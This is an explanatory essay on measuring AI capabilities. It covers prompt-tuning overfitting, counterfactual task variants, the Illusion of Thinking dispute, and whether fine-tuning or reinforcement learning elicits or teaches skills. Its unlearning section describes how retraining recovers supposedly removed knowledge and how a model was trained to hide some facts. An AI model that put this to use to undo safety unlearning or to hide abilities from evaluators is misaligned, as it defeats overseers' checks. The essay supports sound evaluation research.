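Testers who try many prompts and report the best score can overestimate how much prompting helps. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly however the prompt is worded, and testers try 50 prompts on 20 questions. By chance alone, the best prompt will typically score about 75%. The same prompt will score about 50% on new questions, so the apparent 25-point gain from elicitation isn't real.

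AISI drew up a checklist to make such experiments more reliable. It asks researchers to:

- set a suitable baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a pilot study;
- keep test material from leaking into the data they use for development, and allow for differences between the two;
- report results in a consistent format, including methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them;
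- find and fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.

AISI treats the more intuitive parts, such as how to write a good prompt, as norms that will change with experience.

The International Network's guidance recommends a split based partly on AISI's protocol. Testers should divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. They shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning. The percentages are only a starting point, since a very large benchmark doesn't need most of its tasks for tuning. The Network calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

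It also asks testers to record each change, their reason for it and its effect, and to state the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the company that served the model and whether its safeguards were on. Published results often include much less. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues collected for scores on their benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit. A reader of those scores can't tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the model ran out of tokens.

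### Is it still the model's ability?

Testing a model with elaborate prompts and tools may end up measuring the scaffold, or the skill of whoever built it. This is plainly true in some cases, such as a harness that replays recorded human moves. A prompt that walks the model through each step also supplies much of the solution.

One way to check whether a strong result comes from the model or its scaffold is to put a weaker model into the same scaffold. If the weaker model does as well, the result is probably due to the scaffold. The studies of test-time compute offer similar evidence because they changed the model but kept the same type of scaffold. In the work by AISI and Irregular, newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones did, which suggests that the ability to use the budget depends at least partly on the model. AISI says it can't tell exactly how much the model and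 the scaffold each contribute.

There may be no exact way to divide a score between a model and its scaffold. Suppose a weak model scores 10% alone and 15% with a scaffold, while a strong model scores 20% alone and 60% with it. The scaffold adds 5 points to the weak model's score and 40 to the strong model's. Most of the strong model's improvement requires the combination of the two, so any division of the 60% between them would be arbitrary. Testers can still report all four scores, which contain all the information they have on the question.

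How much this matters depends on the claim, as it did with ARC Prize's harnesses. A shared scaffold suits comparisons between models. The score of the model and scaffold together is the right one for judging the risk of misuse, provided that attackers could plausibly make or obtain the scaffold. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different technical skills, subject knowledge and computing budgets.

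The evaluator's skill also affects the result. Lack of skill mostly leads to underestimates, because the evaluator misses abilities that the model has. More skill can't make the model solve new tasks that are beyond it, unless the scaffold solves them instead.

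## What do altered versions of a task reveal?

Besides giving a model better prompts, tools and budgets, testers can change the task itself to learn what a score depends on. In counterfactual prompting, they keep the skill being tested the same, change one other feature of the task or its context, and compare the results. For example, a model with a general ability to add should be able to add in base 9 as well as in base 10. If its score falls in base 9, the base 10 score may have overstated that ability. A low score may likewise understate what a model can do if another change to the task raises it.

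### A paired experiment

Every item in such a test comes in two versions. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where a carry is worth nine rather than ten. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gets item *i* right, the quantity to estimate over *n* items is the mean difference between the versions:

Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*p*ᵢ(altered) − *p*ᵢ(original)].

Suppose a model attempts 100 pairs once each. It gets both versions right in 60 pairs, only the original in 12, only the altered one in 2 and neither in 26. It scores 72% on the original and 62% on the altered version, so the estimate of Δ is −10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If the testers had used unrelated items for the two versions and got the same scores, the margin would have been about 13 points, and they couldn't have ruled out chance as the cause of the drop. Pairing narrows the margin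 because an item that is easy or hard in both versions affects both scores equally.

If a system reliably performs differently on an altered version of a task than on the original, its performance depends on something that changed. The intended change explains the difference only if nothing else that affects performance changed too, which is hard to ensure.

### Scores that overstate an ability

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they altered 11 tasks and gave them to four models. They treat a task as a function of an input and a "world", meaning the conditions that people normally take for granted, such as the number base. A model that uses a general procedure for a task should do about as well when the world changes, if the new version is no harder.

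A model might also fail because it missed or ignored the new instruction, so the researchers added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the altered condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the stated base. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got the following results on two-digit addition.

| Base | Comprehension check | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 solved examples |
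|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding can't explain much of GPT-4's fall in accuracy in base 9. Even if the 10% failure rate on the check applied separately to each of the two columns of digits, GPT-4 would still have got 81% of the sums right. But an early version of Claude passed only 47.5% of the base-9 checks, so its score of 0.9% on the sums is weak evidence about whether it could add.

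GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how common the bases are in text, and see the pattern as a sign of something like memorisation. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program does also fell, from 73.5% to 24.8%, when list positions were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely above chance, when the knights and bishops swapped places. But most scores on the altered tasks were better than chance, and models that did well on the usual versions tended to do well on the altered ones, so the researchers conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

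The last column of the table shows that sixteen solved examples cut the gap between bases 10 and 9 from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu's team emphasises that a gap remained and that further examples were bringing smaller gains. Still, most of the original gap disappeared without any change to the weights, so the model could do a good deal more than the first prompt had shown.

The altered versions may also have been harder in themselves. Base-9 sums have more digits on average, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol. In another task, models had to recall a note from a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might first recall the note in the familiar key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But some altered versions were probably in the training data, and new ones might have produced larger falls in performance.

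All four models date from early 2023 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Their scores therefore can't substitute for results from current models.

### Scores that understate an ability

Developmental psychologists have long worried that a test can underestimate what a child is able to do. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to models. An auxiliary demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, putting a sum into a story adds an auxiliary demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

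To measure the effect of task demands, the researchers tested the same knowledge in a more demanding way and a less demanding way. The more demanding grammar test showed a model two sentences and asked which was more grammatical. The less demanding one checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, so the model had no question to interpret. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the researchers compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between fixed answers. A fourth test, on predicting the last word of a passage, compared reading the word's probability directly with prompting the model for a prediction.

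Across 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the less demanding method generally gave better results, and the difference tended to shrink as models grew. The relationship between this difference and model size was statistically significant in three of the four tests. During one model's training, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one.

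Guessing could explain part of the gap in the reasoning results for weak models, because a model that can't do the task will sometimes pick the right option by luck but will hardly ever write the right answer. The grammar test avoids this problem because both methods offer two options, and the word-prediction test avoids it because neither method offers any. The models also had no fine-tuning to follow instructions, so they probably handled questions worse than a chatbot would. These results don't establish how large the gap is in today's much bigger, instruction-trained models.

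The format of a prompt can be a demand too. Rewording questions shifted average accuracy by up to 15 points in Jo and Wilson's experiment, and it can also change the apparent effect of altering a task. In the addition test, telling GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its score in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2% but raised it in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6%. The gap between bases 10 and 8 was thus 18 points without that instruction and 38 with it. Testers can reduce this problem by trying several wordings on both versions of every item and averaging the differences. Hu and Frank similarly showed each pair of sentences in both orders, so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out.

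### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), started an argument about whether a test had exposed a limit on reasoning or merely added another demand. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a well-known contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. This suggested that the older questions had leaked into training data. The researchers instead used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, and checked every move with a simulator.

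In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. Near that point they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, though they had plenty left. The Apple team called this a collapse and inferred that there is a basic limit on how these models reason.

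Lawsen (2025) quickly replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the Apple team had scored models as failing on six or more. The team later dropped those cases, but answered that the models it tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

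*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reran the river puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with three pairs, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, one pair can ferry all the others across, so the solution for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but repeats the same round trip, and so the number of pairs is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

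### Did the models run out of room or lose their way?

The models may have failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because they couldn't work out or follow the procedure. Or they may have been able to do both, but failed because the test required a very long answer with no mistakes.

Lawsen first suspected output limits. But at about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within a budget of 64,000 tokens, and he accepts that the models failed well before 12 disks. He suggests instead that they cut their answers short, and cites one output that broke off with a remark about length. That may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, so those answers had a problem other than length. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time from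 the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lack of a method is also an unlikely cause of the failures. When the Apple team put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The team took this as evidence that the models couldn't carry out explicit steps. Critics replied that the models had already learned this famous algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new. The team then pointed to the same result on a less familiar puzzle with checkers.

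Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy. He ran few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common online, so a model could have recalled one. Models no longer have to list every move in this version, but it tests whether they can describe a procedure rather than whether they can carry it out. The Apple team refused to allow tools for this reason, comparing them to software in an exam on integration by hand.

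Another possibility is that small slips add up. If each move is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is *q* raised to the number of moves, with *q* = 0.99:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Whole-puzzle accuracy falls steeply even though the model is equally good at every move. Such a fall is therefore no evidence of a breakdown in reasoning, and testers have to look at errors per move to find out whether one has occurred.

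That evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which would be unexpected if its error rate were constant. When the Apple team removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, it failed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky draws weren't the main cause, though a model with no randomness can still make slips. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed for long tasks. They found that a model made more mistakes once its own earlier mistakes were in its context, and that reasoning reduced this effect. If slips make further slips more likely, long puzzles would be even harder than the table suggests.

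*BeyondBench* (2025) also reports, in its seven-disk case study, that reasoning models set the problem up correctly but later lost track of where the disks were. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a stricter test, which stated the rule for each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell in the pattern expected from accumulating small random errors. This suggests slips rather than a failure to reason, though a different process could produce a similar curve.

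If models fail at large versions of the puzzle because of slips, they should succeed with a scaffold that handles slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that broke the 20-disk puzzle into small pieces and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Whoever designed the decomposition deserves some of the credit, but the result rules out the idea that large versions contain steps the models can't do.

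### A puzzle with no famous solution

Lawsen's program test left open whether the models had recalled a well-known program. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested much newer models on randomly generated puzzles, which are very unlikely to be in any training data. In each puzzle, a hidden rule labels rows of zeros and ones. The rule is a list of terms, each of which flips the label if three particular digits are all 1. Other digits in the row switch terms on or off. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows, and must name which three of twelve digits the next term checks. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

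To find the next term, the model must cancel the effect of all the earlier ones. A longer list adds more of this calculation, but the number of rows needed stays the same. The results for two leading models were:

| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
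| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

(Four more of Sol's runs with code ended in server errors.) The models could write a working program for an unfamiliar problem, so ignorance of the method can't explain why they failed without code. The collapse without tools was also real, and it still occurred in models a year newer than those Apple tested.

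Koplow and colleagues tested two smaller models to check whether the gain came from running the code or from the chance to revise. After each model had solved one step with code, the researchers left the successful program in the prompt, switched off code execution and allowed three revisions on the next step. Both models scored below 1%, so the gain came from running the code.

This resolves much of the Apple dispute, because the two sides made claims about different test conditions. Reasoning models can often find a procedure that they can't reliably carry out unaided over hundreds of steps.

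### A control for each added demand

Nearly every altered task in this dispute changed more than its designer intended. Adding disks made the answer longer as well as the puzzle bigger, adding actors made the river impossible to cross, and asking for a program tested a different skill. Each side effect needs its own control. For example, a simple search program can confirm that every item has a solution, and a comprehension check can show whether the model understood the new rule.

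For a demand such as length, testers can add the same demand to a task that doesn't need the skill. They might ask a model to copy out a list of 255 Hanoi moves. Suppose, hypothetically, that accuracy on the puzzle falls from 95% to 10% between five and eight disks, while accuracy at copying solutions of the same two lengths falls from 100% to 70%. The estimate of the fall that length alone doesn't explain is then

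(95 − 10) − (100 − 70) = 55 percentage points.

The subtraction assumes that length hurts performance equally in both tasks. It may hurt more in the puzzle, where the model has to keep track of the disks as it writes, so the 55 points are a rough estimate. Matching the difficulty of two versions is even harder, and Wu's team doubts that an objective measure of difficulty exists for some tasks.

### Variants that nobody tried

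If a model does worse on one altered version of a task, its skill is not fully general, but that result doesn't show how it would do on other versions, even closely related ones. GPT-4 placed objects correctly from compass directions 98% of the time under the usual layout. Its accuracy was 71% when north and south were swapped, 23% when east and west were swapped, and 9% when the map was turned upside down. A tester who tried only the north-south swap would have thought the skill fairly robust. PaLM-2 improved under that swap, perhaps because some plotting software uses vertical coordinates that increase downwards.

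Evaluators cannot test every version of a task. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. Ten features with five settings each give almost ten million combinations. A general-purpose model can also be given tasks that nobody has listed, such as solving an equation in Latin verse.

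Testers can conclude more if they define a family of variants and draw from it at random. The average result then estimates the family's average, as it does for randomly generated circuits of a given size. It is less informative about rare failures. If a model fails on 1% of the variants, a sample of 30 will miss all of them about 74% of the time. The researchers picked Wu's alterations by hand, partly because they expected them to be revealing, so the average fall across the 11 tasks isn't an estimate for altered tasks in general.

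A conclusion about tasks outside the family has to rest on an explanation of why the score changed. If a model without tools fails because a task requires long exact calculation, it should also struggle with other tasks that require it, including ones that look nothing like a puzzle. The point at which it fails is harder to generalize. Koplow's team expects the depth at which performance collapses, and the tools that would prevent the collapse, to differ from task to task.

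## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Putting sixteen solved examples in the prompt closed most of the gap between GPT-4's scores in base 10 and base 9, without changing its weights. Testers can also fine-tune a model on such examples, which may raise its score much further. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model may have learnt the skill during the test.

Whether fine-tuning reveals a dangerous skill or teaches it affects how much the skill should worry people. Somebody with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, but to teach it a new one, they must first find the data.

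### Reading the amount of training

A fine-tuning probe is a small amount of further training used to test whether a model already had an ability. Testers train the model on some examples, measure its performance on tasks they held back, and repeat this with larger sets of examples. Harding and Sharadin suggested that the less training a model needs, the more likely it is that it already had the ability.

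Testers can only judge whether a model needed little training by comparing it with another model. If a model learns to translate a rare language after 200 examples, that number means little until testers train a model that has never seen the language in the same way. If the second model needs 20,000 examples, the first probably already knew a good deal about the language. The two models should be alike in other ways, since a larger model may learn faster.

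Whether fine-tuning teaches an ability also depends on the training signal. A demonstration, which is a worked answer the model is trained to reproduce, can contain the knowledge the testers are looking for. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a grade for each attempt. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each grade carries only about 0.011 bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong". An ability that appears after a little reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to have come from the grades. A long run is harder to interpret, since a million grades at that rate could carry about 11,000 bits.

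Reinforcement learning also needs some success to start from. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail, which would leave training with nothing to reinforce. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem, but somebody has to write good ones. If the model's hidden ability exceeds the writers', training may teach it to imitate their weaker work.

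### Measuring what the training added

Counting examples is a crude way to measure training, because one example may tell a model much more than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits instead. They start from a standard measure of error, the loss, which for one example is

ℓ = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct answer).

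A correct answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave 1/16 costs 4 bits. During the first pass through the *n* training examples, the tester records the loss on each one just before the model trains on it. After training has finished, which may take several passes, the tester measures the average loss on new examples, *L*. The excess description length is then

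EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*.

Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one, and after each answer they both train their copies on it. The sum of the losses is the number of bits she has to send. *n* × *L* is the number of bits she would need to send the answers to *n* new questions using the finished model. The difference is the part of her message that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

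If the answers are random, this difference should be about zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model with new questions. A positive difference therefore indicates that the model has learnt something general, not just that it has trained for a long time. The difference can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse at new questions.

### Four bits or four hundred

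Two of the paper's toy models show how the measure separates eliciting an ability from teaching it. Suppose an invented language has 100 words, each with one of 16 possible meanings, and every training example gives the meaning of a word picked at random.

Model A knows none of the words and has to learn each one separately. It guesses the meaning of an unfamiliar word, which costs 4 bits, and gets a familiar word right at no cost. After *n* examples, the share of words it hasn't seen is about *e*^(−*n*/100). Each word costs 4 bits only the first time, so the losses add up to 400 × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/100)), while the average loss on new examples is 4 × *e*^(−*n*/100). Therefore

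EDL = 400 × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/100)) − 4*n* × *e*^(−*n*/100).

After 100 examples, this is 253 − 147, or 106 bits.

Model B has already learnt 16 complete dictionaries that differ on every word, but not which one applies. Its first answer is also a guess, which adds 4 bits to its EDL. That first example identifies the right dictionary, and the model makes no mistakes afterwards, so its EDL stays at 4 bits however many examples follow.

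| Examples | Model A, total bits | Model A, bits per example | Model B, total bits | Model B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 106 | 1.1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 238 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 384 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.004 |

Before training, both models get one word in 16 right, so no ordinary test could distinguish them. By the end, both get nearly everything right, but Model A has absorbed 400 bits and Model B only 4. The bits per example fall from the start for Model B, but for Model A they rise until it has seen about 180 examples and then fall. Donoway and colleagues expect these patterns in real models too.

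A small total of bits absorbed is a sign that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability, but only if performance has improved a lot. After ten examples, Model A has absorbed just 2 bits because it has hardly learnt anything.

A yes-or-no answer can give a model at most one bit of information, on average, about which rule applies. Donoway and colleagues also say that an answer can give more than one bit, which is true only when the answer is surprising. Even a model that has learned all the rules perfectly will therefore need about ten answers on average to identify one of 1,000 equally likely rules, which is still very few.

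### How well the measure works

The paper previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with open models of up to 14 billion parameters, in which the researchers varied what a model had been taught beforehand. When they first taught it the skill in another form, such as multiplication in a different notation, learning the target task took 10 to 100 times less information, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of eliciting. This is better evidence than the curves alone, because the researchers knew what the model had already learnt. *Bits That Count* reports similar controlled experiments, in which a few bits from a single example were in many cases enough to elicit a large fraction of a model's best performance.

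The number of bits also depends on how the tester trains the model. A low learning rate makes each training step smaller, so the model improves slowly and the early losses add up to a larger sum. Comparisons between models therefore need the same training method. Learning the format of an answer can also look like learning the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer. Their analysis covers training on demonstrations and doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning.

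An average over many questions can hide a rare skill. If a rule lowers the loss by 4 bits on each question it applies to, but applies to only 1% of questions, it lowers the average loss by only 0.04 bits. Testers worried about one dangerous subject should therefore measure performance on that subject separately.

Many real cases will fall between the two toy models. A model that had already learned 90 of the 100 words would need up to 40 bits to learn the rest. The measure can show how much the training added, but no number of bits separates eliciting an ability from teaching it.

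### How much fits into a hundred weights?

Testers can also limit how much training could teach a model by limiting the number of parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and one with every parameter trained. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%.

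A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. A school subject wouldn't fit into that space, so most of the knowledge behind the recovered performance must already have been in the model. However, "up to 50%" is the best case, and some of the gain might come from learning how to lay out an answer. The argument is also weaker for the 95% figure, since 10,000 parameters can hold 40,000 bytes.

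A probe that trains only a few parameters may also fail to bring out an ability the model already has, because those parameters can store too little. Donoway and colleagues report that training a small set of parameters starts to do worse than training them all once the small set has to store more than a certain amount. That limit was a little over 1 bit per trained parameter for teaching an ability, but only 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting one.

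### Testing facts that the training didn't contain

The cleanest way to rule out teaching is to test the model on something that the training examples couldn't have taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Such a model no longer answers questions on the subject, either because it has lost the knowledge or because it has only stopped using it.

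They used sets of facts that were as independent as possible, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. Knowing when some of these events happened doesn't reveal when the others did. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on four-fifths of them, or 628 questions, and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model could suddenly answer those as well, the knowledge must still have been in its weights. They measured this by

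recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods. One increased the model's loss on the facts, another disrupted its internal activity when the subject came up, and the third trained it on wrong answers. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case where the model had learnt the facts in its original training and unlearning did little damage to its other knowledge.

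That ratio includes lucky guesses, so it makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it was. Suppose the original model gets 70% of four-option questions right and the unlearned one gets 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 36.6 of the 45 points above chance, or 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

To check that retraining wasn't teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had not been trained on any of these people and retrained it on four-fifths of the list. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

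Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods now worked much better, with recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. Researchers who test unlearning only on facts they added themselves may therefore overestimate how well it works.

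The test could miss knowledge if a model hides each fact separately, because learning to reveal some facts might not help with the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this problem by making a model hide some invented birthdays while still using others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They still expect the test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of its network.

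These results are from 2024, so newer unlearning methods need their own tests. The design is also hard to apply to skills, because a skill like programming can't easily be divided into two halves such that practice in one doesn't help with the other.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

If a model keeps its old abilities after fine-tuning, researchers should be able to find them inside the network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for them in very small models they trained themselves. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

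Fine-tuning seems to have done roughly this, making a small addition to an existing ability, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons, the network's basic units, restored the model's original ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. At a higher learning rate, fine-tuning could also change the underlying computation, so their conclusion applies mainly to low learning rates.

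They also tried to remove an ability from models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Another model, which had never learnt to write twists, had the same final training. Two of the six fine-tuned models began with the same share of twists as this comparison model:

| Steps of final training | One fine-tuned model | Another fine-tuned model | Model that had never learnt twists |
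|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The comparison model had caught up after 3,000 steps, so a tester who looked only at the final scores would have found no sign of an earlier ability. The evidence of that ability is how quickly the other models improved. The individual percentages are probably rough, since they look like counts out of only 16 stories, but all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the comparison model after both 30 and 300 steps.

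Later work suggests that how fine-tuning changes the weights depends on the method. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, a popular method that trains far fewer parameters, left the model's weights with very different structures. The wrappers in Jain's tiny models are therefore an uncertain guide to what happens in a large model, especially after a different kind of training.

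### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, often by training them on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. This training raises scores considerably, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use old ones more reliably.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each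 had 128 attempts per problem.

For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to somebody who asks once, but the range of problems it can solve has shrunk.

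With so many attempts, the original models might have reached some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school-level problems, the original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The original models also gave a reasonably high probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

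By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, increased the range of problems the model could solve. This is what one would expect if demonstrations can carry new knowledge and grades carry very little.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way past this limit. The researchers used repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability or beyond it. They then gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems and used reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Performance improved across models from three families, both with one attempt and with 256. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher may have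 supplied the new methods.

### What many attempts can settle

If a model can solve a problem by valid reasoning before reinforcement learning, the training can't be what made the solution possible. Failure is harder to interpret. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have up to about a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. Almost any short answer has some chance of appearing, so whether a solution was "in" the original model is really a question of how likely the model was to produce it.

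Part of the disagreement may come from task length. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. Each step was well within the original model's ability, but it would almost certainly not have finished the task in 1,000 attempts. It seems fair to say either that training taught the model to complete the task or that it only strengthened skills the model already had.

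A drop in pass@k after training doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability, either. The model may now give nearly the same answer every time, even though a different prompt or a little more training would bring back the other solutions. Jain's models recovered their old skills in a similar way.

Yue's team tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on problems that a model answers in a single response. The team suggests that longer training and tasks with many rounds of action and feedback might produce new abilities. Their results therefore can't show how much of a current leading model's skill comes from reinforcement learning.

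### Predicting when a skill will appear

Fine-tuning can also give information about models that don't exist yet. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain level of general ability, and then their scores start to rise, which researchers call emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict where the rise would begin, using only models that still scored at chance with ordinary prompting.

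They measured general ability by pretraining loss, *L*, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token and so falls as models improve. They described the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Here *B* is the starting score, *E* is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and *A* is how steeply they rise after that. Fine-tuning on the task increased *E*, which means that weaker models began to succeed, and more training examples increased it further. For *D* examples, Snell and colleagues fitted the curve

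*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *k*, α and *C* are numbers estimated from the data. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. If α were 1, for instance, every tenfold cut in examples would move *E* by the same amount. If scores began to rise at a loss of 2.0 with 6,000 examples and 1.9 with 600, they should begin to rise at 1.7 with six.

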